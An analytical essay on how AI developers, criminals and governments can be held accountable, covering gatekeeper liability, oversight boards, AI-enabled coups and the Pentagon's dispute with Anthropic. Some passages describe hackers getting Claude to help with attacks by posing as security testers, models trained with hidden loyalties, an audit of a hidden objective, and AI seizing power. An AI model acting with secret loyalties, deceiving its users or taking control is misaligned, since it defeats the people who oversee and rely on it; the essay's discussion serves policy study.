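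Selling shares to the public makes a company's executives answerable to one more body, the Securities and Exchange Commission. It can act against executives who mislead investors, and it can ask a court to bar them from running any public company. In 2018 it accused Elon Musk of misleading investors about a plan to take Tesla private. Musk settled by paying $20 million and giving up the chairmanship for three years, but he stayed on as chief executive. If Anthropic's leaders told investors that its models were safer than they knew them to be, they could face the same kind of sanction, regardless of what the trust or the founders' share allowed.

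### An outside board with binding powers

If insiders are too dependent on a company to discipline it, its decisions could go to outsiders. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews what people may post on its platforms, is the main precedent. A founding member of the board argues in Just Security that AI companies should set up similar bodies with binding powers.

Meta's Oversight Board has some independence. Meta chose many of the first members, but the board now recruits its own. Its 21 members come from every continent. It has also ruled against the company in important cases. In 2021 it upheld Facebook's suspension of Donald Trump but said the suspension could not be indefinite, and Facebook then set a limit of two years.

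Meta's Oversight Board can overrule the company on individual posts, but not on its larger decisions. In January 2025 Meta announced that it would stop using outside fact-checkers in the United States. The board later criticised the change as hasty, but could not reverse it. It also cannot dismiss an executive, fine the company or stop Meta from releasing an AI model. Meta agreed to obey the board's rulings on posts because they have little effect on its business and help it answer the charge that Zuckerberg decides everything. Delaying a frontier model could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so an AI developer would have much more reason to limit the powers of a board that could do this, or to abolish it.

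Just Security proposes that an AI oversight board select its own members through open nominations, get its money from an industry-wide fund instead of a single company, investigate emerging risks before anyone is hurt, and give its findings to investors. These changes would make the board harder to capture, but it's unclear why a company would obey a ruling that blocked a launch.

A law could supply the reason by giving an outside board, rather than the government, the power suggested earlier to suspend a release for a few weeks. The law could also require developers to show the board their test results, and make any executive who ignored an order personally liable. Six developers make far fewer major decisions than Meta's users make posts, so the board could examine each decision closely. It would then effectively be a small regulator, and would need a regulator's legal powers, engineers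 and protection from dismissal.

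## Can the threat of punishment prevent misuse?

A regulator that wants to punish a company or its chief executive knows where to find them, but someone who uses an AI system to empty a stranger's bank account may be impossible to find. The law can try to deter that person directly, or threaten the developer so that it stops its customers from doing harm.

### Finding the offender

The threat of prison is credible only if investigators can work out who committed the crime, a task known as attribution. In England and Wales, 7.3% of offences against people or organisations in the year to March 2026 led to a charge or summons, and police closed 40.9% without identifying a suspect (Home Office, *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2025 to 2026*, 2026). The charge rate is higher where evidence is easy to get. Shops have cameras and sometimes detain the thief, and 18.5% of shoplifting offences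 led to a charge in the previous year, compared with 2.4% of vehicle crimes, where police usually don't identify a suspect (Home Office, *Crime outcomes in England and Wales 2024 to 2025*).

Online offenders are much less likely to be prosecuted. The World Economic Forum's *Fighting cybercrime* (2019) cites an estimate that a cyberattack in the United States had a 0.05% chance of leading to a successful investigation and prosecution, compared with 46% for a violent crime. The estimate is old, and it is rough because nobody knows how many attacks go unreported. If it is roughly right, a 20-year sentence amounts to an average of less than four days in prison per attack, and doubling it would add less than four more.

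Repeat offenders run a larger risk of conviction. If each of 1,000 attacks independently carried a 0.05% chance of conviction, the chance of at least one would be 1 − 0.9995¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 39%. Criminals who use AI to attack more often may therefore be easier to deter than the estimate suggests, but only in countries where the police can reach them.

More recent figures also suggest that punishment is rare. The FBI received more than a million complaints of cybercrime in 2025, with reported losses of $20.87 billion, according to TechTarget's *The prosecution gap*. From 2014 to 2021, American federal courts sentenced 2,590 people for offences involving hacking, cryptocurrency or the dark web, about 324 a year. Dividing one number by the other wouldn't give a conviction rate, because they cover different years and offences, and one offender may have thousands of victims.

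Identifying offenders isn't enough either if they can't be arrested. In 2024 American prosecutors charged Dmitry Khoroshev with running LockBit, a group that locked victims' computers and demanded ransoms, but he is believed to be in Russia, which has no extradition treaty with the United States. Deniss Zolotarjovs, who negotiated ransoms for other groups, was sentenced to eight and a half years in prison in May 2026 after Georgia extradited him. The head of one security firm told TechTarget that criminals choose their targets largely by how hard prosecution would be.

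Police can reduce criminals' profits without arresting them. After an operation in ten countries took down the ransomware group LockBit's servers in February 2024, ransom payments to the group fell by 79%. But the number of ransomware groups claiming victims rose from 98 in 2024 to 138 in 2025, so others evidently saw an opportunity.

### More attackers, and less skilled ones

AI has made this kind of crime easier to commit. In November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The attackers combine automated hacking tools with cheap models that anyone can download, or with access to commercial models bought from illegal resellers. The centre said that these tools produce a lot of detectable activity on a network and that good security practice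 would prevent nearly everything it had seen. But detecting an attack doesn't reveal who is behind it.

*Tracking the unseen* (Doyle and Moschetta, 2026) explains that generative AI helps fraudsters impersonate people convincingly in countries whose languages they don't speak. Skilled criminals also sell malware and other services to unskilled ones, so the police have more people to catch. Some of the newer groups consist of teenagers and people in their twenties who want notoriety as well as money. The threat of exposure may deter them less than it would a professional thief.

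### When should a developer have to stop its customers?

Legislators can respond by making the developer a gatekeeper. Kraakman (1986), in *Gatekeepers*, defines gatekeeper liability as liability for private parties who can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate with wrongdoers. Banks, for example, must refuse to move money for people they should have recognised as launderers. Zittrain (2006), in *A History of Online Gatekeeping*, sets out Kraakman's four conditions for using it. They give very different results for hosted models, which run on the developer's computers, and for open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download:

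| Kraakman's condition | Hosted model | Open-weight model after release |
|---|---|---|
| Practicable penalties can't deter the serious misconduct itself | Often true | Often true |
| Gatekeepers have too little incentive of their own to stop it | Partly true, since misusers pay fees but also damage the developer's reputation | Probably true, since the developer rarely learns about misuse |
| Gatekeepers can and will stop it reliably, whatever alternatives the wrongdoer has | Partly true, since the developer can close accounts but users can go elsewhere | False |
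| The law can induce gatekeepers to detect it at reasonable cost | True for some misuse | False |

In September 2025 Anthropic noticed that hackers it believed worked for the Chinese state were using its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations. It closed their accounts, warned victims and informed the authorities. Because it ran the model, Anthropic could watch the attack in a way no police force could. But the hackers had already broken into a few targets. They had got Claude to help by claiming to be doing legitimate security tests.

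A developer that hosts its model, verifies its customers' identities and keeps its logs can also tell investigators who gave an agent its instructions, unless the customer went through an illegal reseller. Requiring developers to look for these resellers would therefore make offenders easier to punish as well as easier to stop.

The third condition is the hardest for hosted models to meet. If only one developer has to block criminals, the criminals will move to another, and if every developer of hosted models has to, they will move to open-weight models. Gatekeeping by these developers therefore mainly prevents harm that open-weight models are not yet capable of. That is still valuable while the most capable models are hosted, because it gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before anyone can download an equally capable model.

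### How strict should the duty be?

If a developer had to pay for every misuse, it would refuse many innocent requests. A fraudulent email can look like a real one from a bank, and a criminal's request to probe a network can look like a security engineer's. The internet lawyer Daphne Keller writes that after Germany threatened online platforms with fines of up to €50 million for leaving up "obviously" unlawful posts, Twitter suspended a satirical magazine and Facebook removed a photograph of a bikini top draped over a speed-bump sign. An AI developer under similar pressure might lock out the security engineers who protect hospitals.

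Holding developers liable only for misuse they knew about has the opposite flaw, since it rewards them for not looking. *The Limits of Gatekeeper Liability* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2017) proposes requiring gatekeepers to report to a single regulator at a lower threshold, which would make a "head-in-the-sand" approach less useful. Banks already have to monitor for suspicious transactions. Huang's University of Chicago thesis notes that HSBC was fined $85 million for inadequate monitoring and risk assessment. By contrast, the US Supreme Court held in 2023 that Google was not liable for aiding terrorists who used YouTube. Without a law like the one for banks, courts will probably treat AI developers more like Google.

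Huang also argues that catching more offenders makes gatekeepers more diligent. Suppose a developer owes $10 million for each criminal gang it should have blocked, but only if the police catch the gang. If they catch 1% of gangs, the developer can expect to pay $100,000 per gang. If they catch 5%, it can expect to pay $500,000. This is true even if shorter sentences leave the gangs' own expected penalty unchanged. Money spent on detectives therefore does more than money spent on longer sentences. (For gatekeepers that only have to report suspicions, Huang finds that the effect could go either way.)

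Gatekeepers can also abuse their position. Van Loo warns in *The New Gatekeepers* that making companies police others could create "an expansive area of unaccountable authority" if legislators design the rules badly. A developer that closes a business's account on suspicion might destroy the business, so the owner should get an explanation and a chance to appeal to someone outside the developer.

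### Before the weights are out

A developer can't close the account of someone who has downloaded its model. It also can't rely on training the model to refuse dangerous requests, because users can retrain it to comply. Zittrain describes a similar problem with music piracy. The file-sharing company Grokster lost in the US Supreme Court in 2005, but the ruling had no practical effect on the use of such software, because newer programs no longer needed a company in the middle. Zittrain expected regulators to turn to the people who write the software and perhaps demand programs that can be recalled. Nobody can recall model weights from a computer disconnected from the internet. The European Commission's power to order a recall could remove a model from download sites, but not from the people who already have it.

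The law can still hold a developer to several duties before it publishes the weights:

- Test the model as a criminal would use it, after trying to remove its safeguards by retraining.
- Keep the most dangerous technical material out of the training data.
- Offer the model on its own servers first, and study how people misuse it.
- Keep the weights private if the tests show that the model gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction.

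Some evidence supports filtering training data. In 2025, researchers at EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from the training data of fairly small models. The models remained poor at the subject even after further training on 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of such text. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it in a prompt, so filtering can't replace the other precautions.

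These duties can limit the benefits of open-weight models, which let universities study AI and let hospitals keep patient records on their own computers. A ban on publishing weights would give up these benefits to stop crimes as ordinary as email fraud, which criminals can commit with models already in circulation. It makes more sense to restrict publication only for models with the few abilities that could cause a catastrophe.

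Once a model is released, other companies may be better able than its developer to prevent misuse. Large models need expensive chips, so many users rent chips from cloud companies, which can identify their customers. Anyone who wants to build a virus from a digital sequence may need to order DNA, and many DNA suppliers already screen their orders. Both checks have gaps, but they can stop some people the developer no longer can.

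### Fraud, cyberattacks and pathogens

Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identifies four factors for choosing between liability, which makes people pay for harm afterwards, and rules set in advance. Liability works better when private parties know more about the risk than the authorities do. Rules work better when those who cause harm couldn't pay for it or might never face a lawsuit. Administrative cost, the fourth factor, often favours liability because courts act only after something has gone wrong, while regulators have to supervise everybody.

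| | Fraud | Large cyberattack | Pandemic pathogen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who knows the risk? | Developers and banks, which see new scams early | Developers know their models, and governments know more about attackers | A few biologists and government agencies |
| Who can pay? | Developers and banks | Developers, up to a point | Nobody |
| Who might escape suit? | Most fraudsters, and developers whose role the victims never discover | Attackers abroad, and developers of downloaded models | Possibly everyone |
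| What costs least to administer? | Standard refunds, since separate lawsuits and advance checks of every message both cost too much | Testing a few models, with lawsuits for the worst attacks | Testing a few models, which costs little compared with the harm |

Fraud is the type of misuse best suited to sanctions after the harm, because stolen money can be returned. The FBI froze $679 million in 2025 after victims reported their losses quickly. Few people would sue a developer over a $5,000 scam, but victims can be compensated without a lawsuit. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most victims who are tricked into sending money to a fraudster, up to £85,000. The sending and receiving banks split the cost, which gives both a reason to prevent scams. Legislators could also make AI developers pay a share if they ignored clear signs of fraud, but only where someone can show which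 model the fraudster used.

Preventing large cyberattacks calls for both liability and regulation. The NotPetya attack of 2017 did about $10 billion of damage worldwide. The United States charged six Russian military officers three years later, and none has stood trial. A developer worth $100 billion could pay for that much damage, so liability would give it a good reason to monitor its hosted models. But compensation can't undo the deaths of patients when a hospital's systems fail, and victims may be unable to prove that an attacker used a particular open-weight model. Governments also know things that developers don't, such as which water systems are easiest to break into. They should require tests and access controls for the most capable hacking models, and keep developers liable for harm the rules don't prevent.

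For a pandemic pathogen, every factor except private knowledge clearly favours rules, and developers have little advantage even there, because much of what matters about biological weapons is secret. The developer would be unable to pay the damages, and investigators might fail to identify the culprit. After letters containing anthrax killed five Americans in 2001, the FBI took nearly seven years to settle on an army scientist as the culprit, and he killed himself before prosecutors could charge him. Unlike anthrax, a pandemic virus spreads from person to person, so investigators might not even agree that anyone had released it deliberately, as the long dispute over the origin of COVID-19 suggests.

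Some people would also ignore the threat of certain and severe punishment. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose founder prophesied the end of the world, tried to spread anthrax in Tokyo in 1993 but used a harmless strain. Two years later it released nerve gas on the city's subway and killed more than a dozen people. Japan executed thirteen members, including the founder, in 2018. Penalties deter people by threatening to make their future worse, so they do little to deter those who expect to die in the attack or who welcome a catastrophe. Prevention is the only defence against such people, and AI makes it more urgent because AI could supply the expertise that Aum lacked.

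### Penalties for breaking the rules

Prevention still depends on deterrence, but of the developer instead of the attacker. Suppose a law requires a developer to test whether its model helps people make pathogens, and skipping the test would save $100 million. If courts could punish the developer only after investigators traced an attack to its model, and there was a 0.05% chance of that happening, the penalty would have to exceed $200 billion to deter the developer. If inspectors check every release and every missing test leads to a penalty, any amount above $100 million is enough. The developer is also easy to find, expects to stay in business, and can be punished before anyone is hurt.

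Rules alone are not enough for the developer either. *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) shows that combining rules with liability is generally better, because regulators may know too little about the risks to set adequate rules. A developer that passes every required test should therefore remain liable if it knew of a danger the tests did not cover. Without that liability, it has no reason to tell the regulator that the tests are incomplete.

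A penalty for publishing dangerous weights works only where a court can reach the developer. If a company in one country publishes a model that can design a pathogen, people everywhere can download it, regardless of their own country's laws. The penalty would have to apply to developers in every country able to train such a model, and some of those developers may be working for their governments.

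## Who can sanction a government that controls advanced AI?

When a government misuses AI, the offender employs the police, prosecutors and regulators who could investigate and punish a company for doing the same.

Governments also write the law and can exempt themselves from it, as the EU did when it excluded purely military and national security systems from the AI Act. Even where the law applies, leaders may be immune from it. The US Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that former presidents have absolute immunity from prosecution for using their core constitutional powers, and at least presumptive immunity for other official acts. People can sue the federal government for damages only where Congress has allowed it.

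Governments can also classify the evidence. In 1948 an American bomber crashed while testing secret equipment, and the widows of three civilians on board sued. The air force refused to hand over its accident report, and in 1953 the Supreme Court accepted the refusal without reading the report. The report became public about half a century later. It described poor maintenance and contained very little about the equipment. A judge would find it even harder to tell whether the logs of a military AI system were sensitive.

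### The checks that remain

| Check | What it can do | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Courts | Declare a programme illegal and order officials to stop | Someone entitled to sue, evidence, and officials who obey |
| Legislatures | Cut funding, demand documents, remove leaders | Technical staff with security clearances, and a majority willing to oppose the government |
| Inspectors | Examine classified systems from the inside | Access to logs and protection from dismissal |
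| Elections | Replace the government | An honest count, and voters who know what happened |
| Officials and soldiers | Refuse illegal orders or report them | A government that can't manage without them |

Most of these checks need information that the government controls. In February 2013 the US Supreme Court dismissed a challenge to one surveillance programme because the claimants couldn't prove that the government had intercepted their communications. Four months later Edward Snowden, an intelligence contractor, revealed that another programme collected Americans' phone records in bulk. The American Civil Liberties Union could then show that it was affected, and in 2015 an appeals court ruled that the programme was illegal. Snowden has lived in Russia since 2013 and faces criminal charges in the United States, so few officials will want to do the same.

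Inspectors are supposed to make such leaks unnecessary, but inspectors are easy to remove. President Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025 without giving Congress the notice the law requires. A judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate anyone.

South Korea's checks worked much better. On 3 December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Some lawmakers climbed fences to get in, and all 190 who reached the chamber voted to end martial law. The Constitutional Court removed Yoon four months later. It noted that soldiers and police had carried out their orders half-heartedly, which had helped the lawmakers vote in time. If the soldiers had cleared the building, there would have been no vote, and perhaps no court ruling either.

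### Coups that need few people

Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that AI could remove the check that saved South Korea. Even dictators have needed soldiers, police and civil servants, who could punish a ruler by refusing to cooperate. A ruler whose AI systems can do these jobs no longer needs their cooperation.

Suppose a plot needs 1,000 people, and each independently has a 1% chance of refusing and raising the alarm. The chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.004%. If AI does most of the work and the plot needs only ten people, that chance rises to about 90%. Soldiers watch what others do, so their decisions aren't independent, but a plot that needs fewer people is still much easier to keep secret.

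*AI-Enabled Coups* identifies three risk factors, one of which is AI that is loyal to a single leader. A president could replace soldiers and officials with systems that follow the president's orders, legal or not. To prevent this, the paper recommends rules on how governments may use AI, including a requirement that military systems obey the law. It also recommends buying critical systems from several suppliers, so that no one person or company controls them all.

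Another risk factor is secret loyalty. The people who build an AI system could train it to serve them while it appears to serve its users, and it could pass this loyalty on to later systems it helps build. A government might then put the system in charge of weapons without knowing whom it really obeys. The proposed safeguards are to have outsiders audit models for hidden loyalties and to protect the training process from tampering.

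Anthropic tested this kind of audit in 2025 by training a model to pursue a hidden objective and asking four teams to find it. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. So auditors need far more access than an ordinary customer has. Even then, they might miss a loyalty that a skilled plotter had tried hard to hide.

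The remaining factor is exclusive access. A few officials or executives could keep for themselves a model that is far better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy or designing weapons. The paper recommends that developers share powerful capabilities with several independent parties, and tell those parties what the models can do and how the developers are using their computing power. A legislature with a comparable model could check the government's work and might notice a plot.

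Sharing a model also creates more opportunities to misuse or steal it. The best compromise is probably to give access to courts, legislatures and independent auditors while keeping the most dangerous models away from the general public.

There is good reason to doubt that an AI-enabled coup is imminent, because a coup still needs people with guns and replacing an army with robots would take many years. But past coups have succeeded with a few battalions, so a plotter wouldn't have to replace the whole army. A government could also use AI to watch its soldiers and find the disloyal ones long before it could do without an army.

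Another objection is that an AI that seizes power for itself is more dangerous than one that seizes a country for its master, because the second would at least be under somebody's control. But a master attempting a coup would have to trust the AI without enough people to check its work, which could give a disobedient system its best chance to take over. Audits and limits on what any one system controls would help against both dangers.

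The hardest problem is that the leaders these safeguards restrain are often the ones who must adopt them. Leaders are more likely to agree to them early, when nobody knows which party or company will have the most powerful models. A president who already commands a loyal AI workforce has little reason to give it up.

### AI agents that refuse illegal orders

If AI replaces officials who might refuse an illegal order, developers could build AI that refuses such orders too. In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues propose that AI agents, especially those working for governments, should obey the law even when their users tell them to break it. They call agents that lack this restraint "AI henchmen". One advantage of a law-following agent over an official is that a ruler can't threaten its family or pension.

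But refusals by AI agents would not be independent, because copies of one model given the same order will mostly do the same thing. In the earlier example, a plotter had to worry about 1,000 separate consciences. With 1,000 copies of one model, a plotter who finds a way to persuade one has probably persuaded them all. The plotter could also retrain the model. The government should therefore not be able to retrain its agents on its own, and it should use models from more than one developer.

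An agent also has to decide what is illegal. In 2002 lawyers at the US Justice Department wrote memos approving interrogation methods that most other lawyers considered torture, and an agent could receive a similar memo. An agent that always accepts the government's legal advice gives little protection against illegal orders, but one that never accepts it will sometimes block lawful orders in an emergency. A reasonable middle course is to refuse only flagrantly illegal orders, such as an order to fire on a parliament, and to refer doubtful ones to a human who doesn't report to the person giving the order.

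Such an agent is no help when the law allows the abuse. This was partly why Anthropic wanted limits on military use of its models that went beyond the law.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to remove every restriction and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of them but insisted on keeping those two.

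Anthropic's Dario Amodei told the Pentagon that existing surveillance law was not written for what AI makes possible, and that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Pete Hegseth, the secretary of defence, called these concerns "understandable" but would not let a supplier hold a veto over the military. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would declare it a supply-chain risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs.

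Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump told every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred companies that do business with the military from "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Anthropic was formally designated a supply-chain risk on 3 March. The next morning, the Pentagon official who had written the case against Anthropic sent Amodei new contract language and said the two sides were "very close".

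Anthropic sued in two courts because the Pentagon had relied on two laws:

| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Military procurement provision dating from 2010 | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Who must pose the risk | "An adversary" | "Any person" |
| What that person might do | Sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a system | Sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product |
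| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August 2026 | Against Anthropic by two votes to one, 25 September 2026 |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair chance to respond beforehand, and exceeded its powers under the 2010 law. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose its suppliers, but found that the law did not let Hegseth ban unrelated business between Anthropic and defence contractors.

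Lin also found the evidence of a security risk thin. In a four-page rationale, the Pentagon warned that Anthropic might use hidden "backdoors" to disable Claude during a war. But by the time of the ruling, no one disputed that Anthropic couldn't alter or shut down a model once the military had it, or see what the military asked it to do. The Pentagon had also given Anthropic a top-secret clearance after 18 months of vetting, when the two restrictions were already in place. And in February Hegseth had considered declaring the company essential to national security, which is hard to reconcile with fearing that it would sabotage the military.

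A week later, a Pentagon official said Anthropic was still designated a supply-chain risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling* (2026). The designation under the 2018 law was still in force because Lin couldn't set it aside. Only the federal appeals court in Washington can review decisions under that law.

The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that Anthropic trains restrictions into Claude, and that these had more than once stopped Claude from doing what government users asked. Anthropic and the Pentagon had also disagreed over whether the contract allowed Claude's use in a military operation abroad. The majority thought this left the Pentagon unsure whether Claude would work when needed.

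Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes other parts of the opinion. The majority assumed that Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that the 2018 law covers what a company does, whatever its motives. Anthropic couldn't alter a model already in use, but this did not reassure the majority, because the military would need new versions and Anthropic would train those too. The majority also rejected the retaliation claim because, in its view, the Pentagon excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions about AI regulation.

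Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought "manipulate" had to mean something deceptive and subversive, as the words around it in the law suggest, and so did not cover a company that openly enforces limits on its product. She warned that whichever company replaced Anthropic would have to accept Hegseth's demands or risk the same label.

The Pentagon's strongest argument is that voters can remove a president but not Anthropic's founders, and that a military can't plan around a tool that may refuse during a battle. This is a good reason to buy another model but a weak one for calling Anthropic a security threat, especially since Amodei had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. The majority's worry about restrictions trained into Claude has more substance than Lin's findings suggest, because nobody outside Anthropic can fully predict how the next Claude will behave. But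 Lin noted in the order that the government conceded the same about every other AI model.

The government quickly imposed a large, credible sanction on a company for declining to help with certain uses of AI. Anthropic's main agreement with the Pentagon was worth up to $200 million, but the company told the appeals court that the designation could cost it hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars in contracts, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. A rival with the same doubts about autonomous weapons now knows roughly what voicing them would cost, which deters restraint in the same way that penalties deter misconduct.

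If restrictions that a developer trains into a model can count as manipulation under the appeals ruling, training an agent to refuse illegal orders might also count. The Pentagon asked only for lawful uses, so it could hardly object openly to such training. But officials who disagreed with the agent about what was lawful could call it unreliable and exclude its developer.

Anthropic asked the full appeals court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (petition quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to agree, because it has reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018. Congress could also settle the matter by amending the 2018 law to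 require evidence of deception or sabotage. Under that change, the Pentagon could still stop buying from a company whose terms it disliked, but it could no longer force its contractors to do the same.

### What can other states do?

Foreign officials don't depend on the offending government for their jobs or budgets, but they have few peaceful ways to punish a powerful government. The UN Security Council can impose binding sanctions, but the United States and China, the leading AI powers, can each veto them. Trade restrictions are more practical. A state that controls a necessary part of the supply chain, such as advanced chips or the machines that make them, can refuse to sell to a government that misuses AI. This works best against countries that can't produce the restricted goods themselves.

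A treaty would give states agreed rules and penalties, but governments can refuse to join. *The AI Regulator's Dilemma* sets out the resulting trade-off in a simple model of companies deciding whether to join a global AI scheme. The same reasoning applies to states, though their penalty would probably be lost trade or technology rather than a fine. The model's numbers are invented and are given here in billions of dollars. Membership is worth 48 and following the rules costs 20. Cheating brings an extra 35 but costs 10 to hide. A member that cheats has a 50% chance of suffering a penalty *F*, and inspectors wrongly penalise an honest member 6% of the time.

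| Choice | Average payoff |
|---|---|
| Join and comply | 48 − 20 − 0.06*F* |
| Join and cheat | 48 + 35 − 10 − 0.5*F* |
| Stay out | 0 |

A state does better by complying than by cheating only if the penalty is above about $102 billion. But if the penalty is above about $467 billion, even an honest state does better by staying out, because it could be wrongly accused of cheating.

Accurate inspections matter more than the exact penalty. If inspectors wrongly penalised honest members 20% of the time, no penalty would work, because it would have to exceed $150 billion to deter cheating and stay below $140 billion to keep members from leaving. Catching more cheats lowers the minimum penalty needed to deter cheating without discouraging anyone honest from joining.

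In the model, joining the treaty also becomes more valuable as the treaty covers more of the world's advanced AI. With a penalty of $146 billion, joining is worthwhile only once members hold more than 36% of the world's advanced AI capacity. This makes it hard to start with small countries and add the United States and China later. Members can encourage others to join by putting countries that stay out at a disadvantage. The Chemical Weapons Convention does this by banning trade in certain chemicals with countries that haven't joined.

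### The record of weapons inspections

Arms control offers some encouragement, because inspectors are good at confirming that a willing government has done what it promised. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846, and each let the other's inspectors watch. By 2023, members of the Chemical Weapons Convention had destroyed all their declared stockpiles, more than 70,000 tonnes, under international supervision.

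Nuclear inspectors have been less successful with governments that cheat. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme in the 1980s while inspectors regularly visited its declared facilities. The inspectors had little power to look elsewhere and discovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991. Many countries have since accepted a stricter protocol that gives inspectors wider access, but signing it is voluntary.

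In 1992, inspectors in North Korea found that the country's account of its plutonium didn't match their samples. But other governments couldn't agree on a response severe enough to change its policy. North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and it tested a bomb in 2006. The sanctions that followed have hurt its economy without making it disarm.

Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013 under threat of American air strikes and handed over about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals. It kept some back, and in 2017 its air force killed dozens of people with sarin, a nerve gas. Russia used its veto that year to end the UN investigation that had blamed Syria. The convention's other members suspended Syria's voting rights in 2021, a penalty unlikely to deter a government that had gassed its own people.

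AI would be easier to inspect than these weapons in one respect, because training the most capable models takes large data centres full of chips that only a few companies can make. Inspectors could count the chips and check how much electricity they use. But a state can use the same chips to run a hospital's chatbot or plan a cyberattack, so counting them would reveal little about their purpose. To learn more, inspectors would need to see how the state trains its models, and the state would fear that they were stealing its secrets. An honest government that refused to show its code might be mistaken for a cheat, and such mistakes keep honest states from joining.

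The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty collapsed in 2019, when the United States withdrew after accusing Russia of deploying a banned missile. The two countries had argued for years about the missile, even though it was a physical object that satellites could photograph. A dispute over what a secret AI model can do would be harder to resolve, and might have to be resolved in weeks.

### Deterrence by sabotage

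In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that states can deter one another without a treaty. In their view, any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced AI powerful enough to dominate everyone else. It would begin with covert cyberattacks on training runs and, if those failed, go as far as bombing data centres. Because each state expects this, it has reason not to race for dominance. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

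Under the proposal, states would make the arrangement more stable by agreeing on which projects would provoke an attack and how it would escalate, and by building data centres far from cities. The arrangement would deter states without holding them accountable in Grant and Keohane's sense, since the attacker would be both judge and enforcer.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney argue in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025) that the comparison with nuclear weapons is misleading. A missile launch is easy to see, but a rival may not know how close an AI project is to a breakthrough, especially if the last step is a software improvement. A state may therefore act too late if it waits for certainty, or start a war over an ordinary research project if it acts on suspicion. Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that deterrence has never depended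 on perfectly clear lines. That is true, but nuclear powers have come close to war over misunderstandings even with much better information.

The critics also doubt that sabotage would delay a project for long. The Stuxnet computer worm, which the United States and Israel are widely believed to have made, destroyed about 1,000 of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009, but Iran replaced them within months or a few years at most. Israel's bombing of an Iraqi reactor in 1981 may have backfired. *Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011) found that Iraq had no firm plan for a bomb before the attack but began a determined secret programme afterwards. A government that expected strikes on its data centres could likewise move them underground or scatter them, which would make them harder to inspect.

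A threat to bomb a data centre in a nuclear-armed country is also very hard to make credible, because carrying it out could start a war that kills millions. A government would do it only if it thought the alternative was even worse. Some governments may believe that about a rival's AI, but the target can't be sure which ones do. That uncertainty might make the target cautious or tempt it to gamble that the threat is a bluff.

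To work, even a believable threat of sabotage needs a believable promise to stop if the other side complies. Libya gave up its nuclear weapons programme in 2003, and in 2011 NATO aircraft helped rebels overthrow its leader. North Korean officials have cited Libya as a reason to keep their own weapons. A government asked to slow down its most advanced AI project would want to know what its rivals would do once it had fallen behind.
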